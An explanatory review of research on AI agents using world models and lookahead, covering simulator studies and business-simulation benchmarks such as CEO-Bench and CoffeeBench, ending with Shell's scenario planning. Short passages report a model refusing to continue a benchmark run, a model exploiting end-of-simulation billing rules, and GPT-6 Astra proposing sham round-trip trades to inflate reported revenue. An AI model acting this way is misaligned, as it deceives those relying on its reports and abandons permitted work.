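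Before each move, the program simulates holding down each available button for 8 frames, or 16 in a skiing game. It gives the predicted results to a language model, which picks a move. The real game can start from the same saved position, so Dong and colleagues could also run every simulated move in the real game and check whether the player ended up on exactly the same pixel as in the simulation.

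In *Montezuma's Revenge*, a maze game with ladders, ropes and a patrolling skull, the program correctly predicted the results of 48.7% of the moves the agent chose. PoE-World, an earlier method that combines many small programs, was right for 0.3%, and a language model that predicted the results in words was right for about 2%. Yet with the same language model choosing the moves, the agents using these three methods all reached five of the game's eight subgoals, as did an agent that could try out each move in the real game first.

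Other results also show only a loose link between accuracy and success. Dong and colleagues made 56 comparisons between two world models of different accuracy, and report that the more accurate one did at least as well in 44. But 28 of those were ties, so it did better in 16 and worse in 12, which is not far from chance. Each result also came from a single run. In the shooting game *Assault*, one agent scored 84 with the program's predictions and 21 with perfect ones from the real game, and luck is the most likely explanation.

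The programs don't model chance, so a move that is safe in the simulation can still fail when an enemy appears at random. Exact position may also be the wrong thing to measure if the agent only needs to know whether it will fall. Even when the predictions are good, an agent may use them poorly.

A program makes errors easier to locate. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the language model that predicted in words was correct 99% of the time when the agent did nothing and never when it moved left or right. The program was correct about half the time for left and right but almost never for up and down, so a programmer would know to check the code for ladders.

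### Why rollouts drift, and why agents replan

All these world models become less reliable as rollouts get longer. Liu and colleagues found that the facts in imagined ALFWorld states matched those in the real states less closely with every added step. The agent's success rate peaked at a rollout depth of three. *PatchWorld* (2026), which builds programs that simulate seven text environments, scored the overlap between predicted and real text from 0 to 1. The score of its simplest version fell from 0.56 after one step to 0.40 after five, while its best version still scored 0.58 after five.

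Predictions drift partly because each added step is another chance for error, and partly because each prediction becomes the input for the next. According to *PatchWorld*, small errors in wording then build up unless the model also keeps a lasting record of the situation. For web pages, a world model can describe only what changes instead of writing out the whole page. Li and colleagues report that this works about as well over short horizons but gets worse fastest as the horizon grows.

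A rollout can also reach situations that the world model's training data didn't cover. *From Word to World* trained a world model on the behaviour of a capable agent, GPT-4o, in ScienceWorld, then had the weaker GPT-4o-mini act inside it. When replayed in the real environment, those simulated actions succeeded only about half as often as GPT-4o-mini did by acting there directly. Training the world model on four agents raised that ratio from 0.49 to 0.81, even though GPT-4o-mini was not one of the four.

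No world model can work out from the words "blue cotton shirt" which shirts a shop has in stock, because the words don't contain that information. In WebShop, action sequences that GPT-4o planned in simulation succeeded in the real environment 56% as often as GPT-4o did when it acted there directly. When the simulation started from real search results, the figure rose to nearly 100%.

Agents usually replan after each real observation because prediction errors compound along an imagined path. The agent takes one action, observes the result, discards the rest of its imagined path and plans again from the new state. Suppose each simulated step has an independent 95% chance of being right. If an agent imagines all eight steps of a task at the outset and follows that plan blindly, there is a 66% chance that all its predictions are right. If it instead looks three steps ahead before each action,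 each projection has an 86% chance of being right, and earlier prediction errors don't carry over.

Replanning doesn't correct a mistake that the world model makes every time, as when the model is a program that always gets ladders wrong. It also comes too late for actions that the agent can't undo. The shop's agent can correct a bad bread order the next day, but not a signed lease.

*From Word to World* tested lookahead on an action of this kind, the final purchase in WebShop. The agent simulated the purchase and went ahead only if the world model predicted success; otherwise it kept shopping. With up to four checks allowed, GPT-4o's success rate rose from 29% to 34% and GPT-5's from 51% to 54%. With up to fifty, GPT-4o's reached 37%, but GPT-5's fell back to 51.5%. The researchers attribute the drop to repeated checks changing the text the agent works from, and therefore its behaviour,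 which makes the simulations match reality less well. They recommend two to ten checks.

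## Agents given an accurate simulator: a test of whether they use it

An agent that looks ahead can still choose badly, either because its world model predicted the wrong result or because the agent made poor use of a correct prediction. Most experiments can't separate these causes, because their world models make mistakes. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2026) ruled out the first cause in four of its eight sets of tasks by giving agents an exact copy of the environment to practise in. Most of the agents did no better with it, and several did worse.

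### How the test worked

The agents were vision-language models, which take images as well as text as input. At each turn, the agent writes up to three actions and chooses where to run them. In the paper's notation,

(cₜ, aₜ) = A(Tₜ)

where A is the agent, Tₜ is the record of everything so far, aₜ is the action and cₜ is either E, the real environment, or W, the simulator. If the agent chooses W, the software runs the action in the simulator, shows the agent up to three images of the result and leaves the real environment unchanged. Real and simulated results go into the same record. The agent has 15 turns, and a simulation uses up a turn just as a real move does.

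The four interactive tasks were playing a lake game like the one Holt and colleagues used, finding an object in a 3D room, moving blocks with a robot arm, and solving Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. Qian and colleagues chose the lake game and Sokoban partly because some mistakes in them can't be undone, such as falling into a hole or pushing a box into a corner. Trying a move in a simulator first should be most useful in such cases.

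For these tasks, the simulator was a clone of the current environment, running under the same rules, so errors in the simulator can't explain the failures. The other four sets of tasks were multiple-choice questions about objects in pictures. A picture has no environment to clone, so the agents could instead describe a change in words and have Wan2.1, a video generator, draw it. Its images sometimes contained errors that could confuse the agents.

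Qian and colleagues tested nine models under three sets of instructions. One set didn't mention the simulator, another offered it as an option, and the last made the agent simulate before every real move. The table shows average results on the interactive tasks.

| Model | Episodes with a simulation, when optional | Success, simulator hidden | Success, optional | Success, compulsory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
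| GPT-4o-mini | 27% | 27% | 22% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 18% | 40% | 36% | 30% |
| GPT-5-mini | 61% | 41% | 43% | 16% |
| GPT-5 | 21% | 47% | 48% | 38% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 66% | 42% | 38% | 27% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 99.6% | 35% | 27% | 23% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 7% | 20% | 20% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 53% | 40% | 34% | 24% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 22% | 37% | 33% | 24% |

The newest models tested here date from 2025, and Qian and colleagues left out Claude and Gemini because of the cost, so newer agents may do better.

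### When simulation was optional

Larger models tended to simulate less, but size explains at most part of the variation. GPT-5 used the simulator about a third as often as GPT-5-mini, and the largest Qwen model used it less than half as often as the middle one. Qian and colleagues suggest that the larger models rely more on their own reasoning. However, the smallest Qwen model used the simulator least of all nine models, and Llama-4-Maverick, the larger of the two Llama models, used it in almost every episode.

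Only the two GPT-5 models had higher average success with the simulator, and their gains are small enough to be due to chance. The published percentages correspond to 684 episodes per model. Adding the simulator turned 64 of GPT-5's failures into successes and 58 of its successes into failures. Its success rate rose from 77% to 89% on the lake and from 6% to 14% in Sokoban, but each had only 64 episodes, so it gained eight successes on the lake and five in Sokoban. In the 3D room, its success rate fell from 74% to 71%.

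Llama-4-Maverick's 8-point drop is harder to attribute to chance. It did worse in 134 episodes and better in 79, and it used the simulator in nearly all of them.

The comparison is weak evidence about the effect of simulation for models that rarely simulated. Qwen2.5-VL-72B ran simulations in only one of its 300 episodes in the 3D room, but 93 episodes ended differently once the instructions mentioned the simulator, 46 for the better and 47 for the worse. The longer instructions or small random differences between runs must have caused nearly all of these changes. Qian and colleagues count these changes as cases where the world model "helps" or "hurts", which makes its influence look larger than it was.

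On the visual questions, average accuracy changed by no more than a point for all nine models. Most of them rarely used the video generator. GPT-5 never used it, while the two Llama models used it for more than a third of the questions. Avoiding it may have been sensible for GPT-5, since a video generator shows what the agent describes and can't show what actually happened between two photographs.

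### When simulation was compulsory

Every model did worse on the interactive tasks when it had to simulate first than when it had no simulator. Qian and colleagues conclude that agents misuse simulations and that forcing them to simulate makes this worse.

The turn limit probably explains part of the loss, because an agent that simulates before every real move can use only about half its turns for real moves. In the 3D room, GPT-5 ran an average of 6.7 simulations per episode, and its success rate fell from 74% without the simulator to 58% with it. On the lake, which takes fewer moves, GPT-5 ran only 1.7 simulations per episode and succeeded 91% of the time, its best result in any of the three conditions. Qian and colleagues report no meaningful difference in the number of turns between conditions, but in their figures GPT-5's average rises from 7.7 to 11.3 and GPT-4o-mini's from 9.3 to 14.4,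 close to the limit of 15. A test that fixed the number of real moves and didn't count simulations toward the limit would show how much of the loss comes from misusing the simulator.

The instructions may also have made agents trust the simulator too little by describing its output as "predictive, not authoritative", although in the interactive tasks it was as accurate as a simulator can be. An agent that relied on its own judgment instead was partly following the instructions.

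### Three ways to go wrong with a good simulation

To find out why simulations helped or hurt, Qian and colleagues studied 60 cases by hand, sorted the reasons into categories and had GPT-4o label the remaining cases. GPT-4o's main reason matched the human one in 82% of the 60 cases, and the researchers found its labels reasonable in 20 other cases. Like the counts, the labels don't separate the effects of simulation from luck, because GPT-4o would have given a reason even if an outcome had changed by chance. The categories are still useful because they separate three decisions an agent has to get right: what to simulate, how to read the result and how to act on it.

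An agent with a simulator can go wrong by testing too few options. Qian and colleagues give the example of an agent locked in a room, which could break down a metal door or crawl through an air vent. It simulates both, finds that the door won't break and that the vent leads outside, and takes the vent. If it had simulated only the door, it wouldn't have learned that the vent was a way out. Qian and colleagues found that real agents often simulated only one future. Agents also fail to simulate when they should. With the simulator available, GPT-5 failed 55 of 64 Sokoban puzzles and used the simulator in only nine of the 64. Simulating one push would have shown whether a box was about to end up in a corner.

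A simulation is hardest to interpret when the agent runs it to confirm a guess. The instructions for the visual questions include a sample in which the agent must decide whether a chair moved left or right between two pictures. The agent suspects left, has the video generator move the chair left in the first picture, and compares the result with the second. But if the chair moved right, the generator will still show it moving left, and the agent may decide that the result is close enough. Qian and colleagues warn about this and recommend simulating several possibilities and choosing the one that fits best. Their own sample simulates only one direction, so the instructions may have led some agents to do the same.

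An agent that has read a simulation correctly still has to act on it. When simulation was compulsory in the 3D room, GPT-4o-mini averaged 13.9 simulations per episode and had less than one turn left for real moves. Its success rate fell from 26% to 5%. Llama-4-Scout did something similar by choice, running 7.8 simulations per Sokoban puzzle and solving 3% of the puzzles. The shop's agent would make the same mistake if it simulated bread orders all morning and missed the baker's deadline. Across the experiment, episodes with more simulations succeeded less often, though hard tasks could have caused both the extra simulations and the failures.

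Qian and colleagues think prompts alone won't fix these habits. They suggest training agents with rewards for simulating at the right moments and for testing different options. Two papers from June 2026 try other remedies.

### Training an agent to predict its own success

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Internalizing the Future*, use a single language model with no separate simulator. Before each action, the model writes a short account of how the task is likely to go, some keywords for the main milestones, and the probability that its plan will succeed. Then it reasons about what to do and acts. The software can score this probability forecast when the task ends.

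Zhang and colleagues first tried to teach this with examples of the right format followed by reinforcement learning, but the model learned to write convincing predictions that were often wrong. They call this the format-capability gap, and argue that the model has to learn to predict before it learns the format.

They therefore start with a large collection of recorded attempts at tasks. At randomly chosen steps, they insert a summary of what happened later and an estimate of the chance of success. Another language model writes both after reading the rest of the record. The model in training sees only what came before that step, so it has to predict what happens later to reproduce the summary. A smaller set of examples then teaches it the format.

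The last stage is reinforcement learning, with two rewards for the quality of the prediction. One depends on whether the keywords turn up in what the agent actually goes on to do. The other scores the stated probability of success:

R = I − (q − I)²

Here q is the probability the agent states, and I is 1 if the agent succeeds and 0 if it fails. If the agent says 90% and succeeds, it gets 0.99. If it says 90% and fails, it gets −0.81. If a plan works 60% of the time, an agent that says 60% averages 0.36, while one that says 90% averages 0.27. For any plan, an agent gets the highest average by stating the true probability. The squared term is the Brier score, a common measure of forecasting accuracy.

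The stated probability also affects how much credit the agent's actions get in training. An action gets more credit if the agent was more confident at that step than in parallel attempts at the same task. This provides feedback before a long task ends, but it could also reward overconfidence, which Zhang and colleagues rely on the scoring rule to discourage. The keyword reward has no similar safeguard against predictions that are true but useless, so an agent might earn it by predicting that a search will produce search results.

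They tested the method on search and mathematical reasoning with a small, 2-billion-parameter model, and reported consistent gains over other training methods. Those tasks differ from Qian and colleagues' puzzles, so the gains don't show that the method would help an agent use an external simulator.

The method mainly helps the agent interpret a prediction and act on it. The probability indicates how far to trust the plan, and training rewards the actions along with the predictions. The method does less to help the agent choose what to simulate, because the agent describes one future for one plan. Someone locked in the room with the vent would still have to think of the vent before simulating an escape through it. The model's own predictions can also be wrong, a problem that the cloned environments had removed.

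### Improving the predictions during use

WorldEvolver, the system in *Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), keeps the world model separate from the agent and improves it while the agent works. It does this by changing the world model's input and which predictions the agent sees, without retraining the world model or the agent.

The agent first drafts an action, such as taking a soap bottle from a shelf. WorldEvolver looks up the five past actions with the most similar wording and adds what happened after each to the world model's input. The world model then predicts what the agent will observe next. If the prediction passes a confidence check, the agent sees it and can revise the draft before acting.

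After the agent takes the real action, WorldEvolver stores the result and compares it with the prediction. If, for example, the world model predicted a closed fridge but the fridge was open with an apple inside, a language model writes a rule meant to prevent similar mistakes. Later observations raise or lower the rule's score, and WorldEvolver stops using the rule if its score falls to zero.

The confidence check uses the probabilities that the world model gave to each token of its prediction. For a prediction of n tokens with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the score is their geometric mean:

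q = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

Two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4 would score 0.6. Zhang and colleagues found that thresholds near 0.99999 worked well, so the agent sees only predictions in which the world model gave nearly every token a probability close to 1. Higher scores generally went with more accurate predictions, but the score isn't the probability that a prediction is true.

The stored experience made predictions much more accurate. With Gemma-4-26B, a Google model, the share of exactly correct predictions rose from 3.6% to 52.9% in ALFWorld, the household environment, and from 0.4% to 51.6% in ScienceWorld. The stored experience had a much smaller effect on task completion. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed in at least one of five attempts. ReAct and ReflAct are two ways of prompting the agent. ReflAct adds a step where the agent compares its situation with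 its goal.

| Model and agent | Environment | No world model | WorldEvolver, no confidence check | WorldEvolver, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B, ReAct | ALFWorld | 23.9 | 24.6 | 26.1 |
| Gemma-4-26B, ReflAct | ALFWorld | 26.1 | 24.6 | 27.6 |
| Gemma-4-26B, ReAct | ScienceWorld | 44.4 | 46.7 | 52.2 |
| Gemma-4-26B, ReflAct | ScienceWorld | 42.2 | 48.9 | 50.0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, ReAct | ALFWorld | 49.3 | 43.3 | 50.8 |
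| GPT-5.4-mini, ReflAct | ALFWorld | 50.0 | 44.8 | 47.0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, ReAct | ScienceWorld | 65.6 | 62.2 | 63.3 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, ReflAct | ScienceWorld | 60.0 | 62.2 | 63.3 |

The confidence check improved the result in every row, which supports hiding doubtful predictions from the agent. But there is only weak evidence that the agent does better with WorldEvolver than with no world model. The full system helped Gemma in all four comparisons and GPT-5.4-mini in only two, and the confidence intervals overlap in all eight. The largest gain, 7.8 points, is seven tasks out of 90.

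Zhang and colleagues also tested an adapted version of the prompted Imagine-then-Plan method, in which the world model, not the agent, set how far to look ahead. Agents using it did worse than agents with no world model in seven of the eight comparisons. Liu and colleagues had found that the original version improved performance, so the benefit of imagined paths seems to depend on how the agent gets them.

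Of the three failures, WorldEvolver mainly addresses the misreading of predictions, because it removes many unreliable ones before the agent sees them. It also decides when to simulate, so the agent can't forget to do so or use up its turns on repeated simulations. But it predicts the result of only the agent's first draft action, and the agent still decides what to do with the prediction. In the household and science tasks, Gemma changed its draft action in only 5% to 17% of the steps where it saw a prediction.

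More accurate predictions may not help much until that changes. When Zhang and colleagues cleared the stored experience before each ScienceWorld sequence, the share of exact predictions fell from 51.6% to 20.7%. Success fell by only about a point in a similar test of task completion, where they cleared the experience before each task but kept it across the five attempts. They point out that a wrong prediction matters only if it leads to a harmful action that the agent can't correct.

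## Running a simulated company for 500 days: CEO-Bench

An agent that runs a company may have to wait weeks to see the result of a decision, while one that pushes a box in Sokoban sees it at once. If the company agent cuts back on customer support, it saves money the same day, but the customers it has let down may not leave until their next bill.

In *CEO-BENCH*, Princeton researchers Chen, Narasimhan and Liu (2026) tested whether agents can cope with such delays. They built a simulation in which an agent runs NovaMind, a fictional company that sells software subscriptions, for 500 days. The company starts with $1 million and no customers, and the agent's score is the company's cash at the end. If cash falls below zero, the company is bankrupt and the run stops.

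### What the agent has to predict

The agent writes Python programs that call 34 tools to set prices, buy advertising, pay for product development and server capacity, research the market and negotiate with business customers. It can search a company database of 19 tables and read simulated social media. It can take any number of actions each week before it advances the clock.

The simulation has 26 groups of customers, some of which the agent can discover only by paying for research. Each customer has a maximum price and a minimum acceptable quality, which rises with the price. Every 30 days, on their billing day, the customer picks the plan that exceeds this minimum by the most, or cancels if none reaches it. The agent can't see these preferences and has to infer them from who signs up, cancels and complains.

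The number of new prospects each day is random, and its expected value for a customer group is roughly

reputation × room left in the market × season × economy × social media × demand surges × (leads from advertising + referrals)

Because the factors multiply, a 10% fall in reputation and a 10% fall in the economic factor together cut new prospects by 19%. The agent sees only that fewer people are signing up, and the simulation publishes its economic index late.

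Some effects also linger. The simulation updates a customer's satisfaction each day by

Sₜ = λSₜ₋₁ + (1 − λ)sₜ

where sₜ is how far that day's quality exceeded the customer's minimum, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly satisfaction changes. If λ were 0.9, a bad day would still have 48% of its original effect a week later. Low satisfaction leads to complaints and a worse reputation, which then reduces the number of new customers.

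Meanwhile, customers become more demanding, and competitors raise the quality that everyone expects. Competitors sometimes do this by copying 20% to 50% of the company's general improvements, but improvements aimed at one customer group are harder to copy. When Chen and colleagues removed the competitors from a test with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the task became much easier.

The cash balance is therefore a poor guide to whether a strategy is working. In the best run by any agent, Claude Fable 5 had about $626,000 left on day 30 but finished with $12.6 million.

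### Projections that have to last longer than the agent's memory

At the start of each simulated week, the software clears the agent's record of what it has seen and done. The agent's input then contains only the standing instructions and a memory file that the agent can edit. Chen and colleagues did this because the open-source agent software they first tried didn't manage such long records reliably. The agent can also save scripts and notes in its working directory, but it needs a reminder to open them.

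A projection therefore has to make sense to a reader who remembers nothing else. Suppose that in week 10 the agent starts a research project, which it expects to finish in week 14, and plans to raise prices when the project is done. If it writes "raise prices in week 14", it may raise them then even if the project is late. A better note would be "Project should finish around week 14. Raise prices once it has, unless more than 20% of customers are cancelling by then." This separates the forecast from the plan and gives the agent two signposts to check.

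*YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested note-taking more directly. Its agents ran a simulated startup for a year and could see only the last 20 turns and a scratchpad for notes. About a third of the clients were traps. They offered good money, but once the agent accepted a job, the simulation increased the work until the deadline was almost impossible to meet. The agent could identify these clients only from repeated failures. A note such as "jobs from this client overrun" is a forecast the agent will need months later, when it can no longer see those failures.

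About two-thirds of the runs had no such blacklist in the scratchpad, and half of the twelve models took jobs from trap clients more often than if they had picked at random. These clients caused 47% of bankruptcies, according to He and colleagues. Use of the scratchpad was the strongest predictor of success, though more capable models may both take better notes and run the business better. Five models made a profit on average, and the best, Claude Opus 4.6, turned $200,000 into $1.27 million.

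### How the companies did

Chen and colleagues ran CEO-Bench three times with each of 16 models and ranked the models by their best run. These are some of the results they published in July 2026:

| Model | Cash at the end of the best run | Bankruptcies in three runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $12,630,078 | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $11,313,982 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2,399,209 | 1 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | $365,346 | 0 |
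| Gemini 3.5 Flash | $75,126 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $70,620 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | $33,260 | 2 |
| Grok 4.20 | $0 | 3 |
| Fixed rule-based policy | $15,756,408 | – |

Only the top three models finished any run with more money than they started with. Nine others survived at least one run but lost most of their money, and four went bankrupt every time. In all, 25 of the 48 runs ended in bankruptcy. Caution didn't help Opus 4.7 much. It repeatedly decided to spend less, wait and protect its cash, but even in its best run it lost 93% of that cash.

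Two of the three best runs ended without any customers. GPT-5.6 Sol signed up customers fastest but had none left by day 420. Opus 4.8 built a large customer base early and had lost all of it by the middle of the simulation. Fable 5 kept a smaller group of customers into the final week. The score counts only cash, so a company with $11 million in the bank scores the same whether it has thousands of customers or none.

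The results also depend on the agent software. Fable 5 did worse when it ran in Anthropic's Claude Code, and GPT-5.6 Sol did worse in OpenAI's Codex. Both models took fewer turns per simulated day there. Chen and colleagues suspect the reason was the built-in instructions, which were written for software engineering.

GPT-5.5's result changed between versions of the study. On the June 2026 project page, Chen and colleagues listed it among three models whose best runs ended above $1 million. By July, its best run ended at $33,260, although it had reached $6.58 million partway through a run. Either the setup had changed or scores vary widely from run to run. Chen and colleagues also reported in June that one of three Fable 5 runs stopped because the model refused to continue, and that in the other two, Opus 4.8 sometimes took over requests that Fable 5 had refused. The top score may therefore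 reflect the work of more than one model.

In a 50-day version, no model finished above its starting balance. Chen and colleagues take this to mean that agents are also weak at pursuing short-term goals. But spending on development and advertising has little time to pay off in 50 days, and the test doesn't show how much profit was possible.

CEO-Bench puts the most an ideal company could earn in 500 days at about $2.2 billion, and describes this as a rough calculation of headroom. The figure is very generous, because it includes spending $40,000 a day on general product development, which alone would use up the starting cash in 25 days, before most customers had paid anything.

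### What the agents projected

Each week, every agent had to forecast its cash four weeks ahead. Chen and colleagues compared forecasts from the first four weeks with the actual balances. Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 had much smaller percentage errors than Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.20. The researchers see this as a sign that Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 understood delayed effects better.

Part of the gap may come from measuring error as a percentage. An agent that forecasts $1 million and ends up with $900,000 is off by 11%. One that forecasts $200,000 and ends up with $100,000 is also off by $100,000, but its error is 100%. Models close to bankruptcy therefore get large percentage errors almost automatically. Grok 4.20's runs lasted 36 days on average, and forecasts made in the first four weeks are for about days 35 to 56.

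An agent also controls much of what it forecasts. If it expects to have $700,000 but ends up with $800,000, it can spend the difference to make its forecast correct. An agent that did almost nothing could forecast its cash very accurately and still run the company badly. Because the forecasts were single figures with no probabilities, we can't tell from them whether an agent knew how uncertain they were.

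On day 231, Opus 4.8 used a program it had written to sort customers due for renewal into groups, based on their plan and how long they had been with the company. Only 20 of the 680 early customers on plan B had cancelled, while all 10,613 recent customers on plan A had. Opus 4.8 then applied each group's rate to the customers due to renew the following week, and projected $142,127 in payments, with a worse case of $90,360. This method was sound, because a single average would mislead as soon as the mix of customers changed, but by then only 2,337 of the 15,999 customers across the four groups in its printout had stayed.

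Fable 5's program from day 469 projected cash over the last few weeks. The company had $12,587,222 and 7,061 customers. In the coming week, 2,067 of them would get bills totalling $348,593, and the main unknown was how many would pay and how many would cancel. In the central case, 85% pay, and the week works out like this:

- Payments come to $348,593 × 0.85 × 0.9788, or about $290,000. The last factor seems to allow for payments that fall slightly short.
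- With 310 cancellations, the company has 6,906 customers on average. Each uses 166.4 units of computing a day at $0.03 a unit, which costs about $241,300 for the week.
- Advertising inside the product earns 8.5 cents per customer per day, or about $4,100.
- Operations cost $35,000, and server capacity and a small fixed charge cost about $9,300.

The result is a gain of about $8,500. The program repeated the calculation for other levels of customer loss:

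| Case | Share of billed customers who pay | Change in cash that week |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 90% | +$23,800 |
| Drift | 88%, falling to 76% later | +$17,600 |
| Central | 85% | +$8,500 |
| Down | 65% | −$52,700 |
| Storm | 40% | −$129,100 |

By the same formula, the company breaks even that week if about 82% of billed customers pay, which is only three percentage points below the central case.

Fable 5 also turned these scenarios into a forecast. For the end of week 72, the program printed $12.651 million in the up case, $12.603 million in the central case, and $12.534 million labelled "EV", presumably the expected value, or probability-weighted average. The EV is below the central case because the bad cases are much further from it than the good one.

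The run ended with $12.630 million. The central case was off by about $27,000, or 0.2%, though the comparison is approximate because the projection ran to day 504 and the simulation stopped at day 500. Such a small percentage error may mean little, because nearly all the money was already in the bank and the balance was changing slowly. A forecast of no change would have been off by $43,000. The expected value was off by $96,000, but one outcome can't show that Fable 5 was wrong to allow for a storm.

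In the program, Fable 5 also planned to switch the product to a cheaper, lower-quality tier in week 70, when only 325 customers would get bills, and switch back in week 71, when 2,300 bills were due. It assumed that only 8% of the 325 would stay, but they wouldn't have received another bill before day 500 anyway. In the central case, the switch loses about $39,000 in payments and saves about $133,000 in computing, a net gain of about $94,000.

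Here a projection clearly leads to a choice that makes sense under the simulation's rules. The choice works because simulated customers decide whether to stay only on billing days, and because nothing after day 500 counts. A real company would still want to keep those customers after that. However, $94,000 is less than 1% of Fable 5's final cash.

### If-then notes

For the storm case, Fable 5 planned to move to the cheaper tier and cut operations to a minimum if only 40% of the customers billed in week 68 paid. Chen and colleagues found similar contingency plans in the memos that Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 wrote to themselves. Such plans suit an agent that loses its memory every week, because it can work out a response while it has the details and later only has to check whether the condition is met.

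To compare models, Chen and colleagues counted how often each used the word "if". Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 used it more than the same three weaker models. This measure is crude because it counts both "if churn exceeds 20%, cut the price" and "check if the advert is running", but misses "when churn reaches 20%, cut the price". It also doesn't show whether a condition ever came true, or whether the agent then noticed and did what it had written. Someone could check this for each contingency in the full records of the runs, which Chen and colleagues have released.

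### Did projecting make the difference?

The better models projected more carefully, but they also targeted their spending better. Fable 5 aimed 88% of its development spending at particular customer groups, compared with 51% for Opus 4.8 and 11% for Grok 4.20. Both Claude models also put more of their advertising money into the channel that worked best for each group. A more capable model is probably better at both targeting and forecasting, so the forecasts may not be what earned the money. The comparisons of forecasts and contingencies also cover only five models, and the three weak ones went bankrupt in every run.

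Ranking models by their best run also favours erratic ones. A model that succeeds in a third of its runs has about a 70% chance of succeeding at least once in three runs (1 − (2/3)³). GPT-5.6 Sol came second in the table, but its other two runs went bankrupt around day 190. All the runs also used the same random seed, which fixes part of what happens outside the agent's control, such as the order in which market research uncovers new customer groups. A strategy that did well here might do badly with another seed. More runs would help, but the best Fable 5 run alone cost $265 in model fees.

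The rule-based policy beat every agent without ever looking ahead, which seems to count against projecting at all. It charges fixed prices of $12, $25 and $55 for its three plans. It spends $6,000 a day improving the product for a single customer group and, from day 20, another $750 a day advertising to that group. It adjusts server capacity to recent usage and stops optional spending if cash falls to $100,000.

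But Chen and colleagues chose this policy by running 24 versions of it through the full 500 days and keeping the one that ended with the most cash. Each run was a rollout in a perfect world model, with the same seed as the agents' runs, so the researchers were using lookahead to choose the policy. The agents had no practice runs. The policy also chose its advertising channel from the simulator's own table, while the agents had to work out the best channel from sales data.

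A fairer test would choose the policy on other seeds, without the table, and then run it on a new one. The policy might still beat the agents, since choosing among 24 versions of a simple rule leaves little room for overfitting to one seed. But it has been shown to work in only one simulated future, so it can't yet be called a robust plan. The result does show that a simple, steady strategy, which none of the agents found, could earn more than they did.

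Researchers could test whether projections help by running the same model many times and deleting all forecasts and contingencies from its memory file each week in half the runs. If the companies in those runs earned less, the projections were useful. Qian and colleagues made the same kind of comparison with their simulator.

### Two other simulated businesses

*EnterpriseArena* covers a much longer period. In *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?*, Han, Qian and colleagues (2026) had eleven models manage a company's finances for 132 months. Each month the agent could bring the accounts up to date, try to raise money or do nothing. A successful request raised 70% to 100% of the amount the agent had asked for. The money took one to six months to arrive, so an agent that waited until it was short of cash could easily be too late.

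Only 16% of the runs survived to the end. A company with a constant 1.4% chance of failing each month would have the same odds of surviving 132 months, so even rare mistakes are enough to produce this result. A model with 9 billion parameters did significantly better than one with 397 billion. The agents had a tool for projecting cash flow, but it used assumptions they supplied, so an agent that assumed sales would keep growing would get a projection of growing sales. We can't tell from the survival rate alone whether the agents projected badly or ignored good projections.

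The newest models in CEO-Bench's July results are GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5, but *CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026) tested some newer ones. In its simulation, the agent runs a coffee roaster for 90 days and trades with five other firms, each run by another agent. It has to plan for beans that spoil, a bad harvest and a festival of unknown size on known dates. Claude Sonnet 5.5 earned an average of $15,925 over three runs and GPT-6 Astra earned $14,369.

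CoffeeBench also includes a rule-based policy, which sets prices from its costs and recent market prices and stocks up before the festival. Unlike the one in CEO-Bench, it uses only information that the agents can see. It earned $3,163 on average, and five of the eight models earned more. In a separate test with a revenue target, GPT-6 Astra proposed that it and the rival roaster sell goods back and forth at inflated prices so that both could report more revenue. It put the number it had to report ahead of the business, as did the CEO-Bench companies that ended with plenty of cash but little business left.

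Sugiura and colleagues' results suggest that newer agents can beat a sensible rule that has no inside information, but they don't show that the agents have become better at projecting far ahead. CoffeeBench lasts less than a fifth as long as CEO-Bench, and its agents keep their full history until it approaches a million tokens, when they replace it with a summary, so they have far less need to leave themselves notes about the future.

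## From Shell's scenario workshops to a program that generates scenarios

The agents in CEO-Bench planned inside a simulation that researchers had written, so a correct model of their market existed, but they couldn't see it. No such model existed for an oil company in 1970. It had to decide on refineries and tankers that would take years to build, and their value depended on what a few governments would do. Planners at Royal Dutch/Shell responded by writing several accounts of how the 1970s could go, and their work became the standard example of scenario planning.

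### What Shell's planners did before 1973

From 1965, Shell used a planning system that looked six years ahead and assumed existing trends would continue. Pierre Wack, who later led the scenario work, describes in *Scenarios* (1985) how studies that looked further ahead undermined that assumption. They suggested that oil buyers, who had long had plenty of supplies to choose from, would soon be competing for them.

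The idea of using scenarios came largely from Herman Kahn, an American nuclear strategist who had begun to write alternative futures for companies. *Ghost in a Shell* (2021), a history based on Shell's scenario archive, traces the company's first attempt to a 1967 exercise that Kahn led at the Hudson Institute. The exercise produced two pictures of the year 2000. One was a world of free trade and steady growth, which Shell called the Belle Epoque. In the other, the "world of internal contradictions", governments took control of energy and the big oil companies declined.

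Wack tried the technique at Shell's French company. He combined two uncertainties, whether natural gas would be plentiful and whether France would open up its oil market, into four scenarios. He was disappointed because each scenario suggested an obvious strategy, but the strategies conflicted. The first scenarios for the whole Shell group, in 1971, had the same fault. Shell's top managers were used to risking millions on a single well, but they could reason from geology then, and the scenarios gave them nothing comparable to reason from.

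The planners then studied the main actors one at a time. They expected Iran to find more oil than it pumped for about five years. After that its reserves would shrink, so it would have good reason to raise prices and perhaps pump less. Saudi Arabia had enormous reserves but would soon earn more than it could usefully spend, so leaving oil in the ground was a better investment than selling it and banking the money. No exporter had both ample reserves and ample use for the income, so the countries that could meet the fast-growing demand had little reason to do so.

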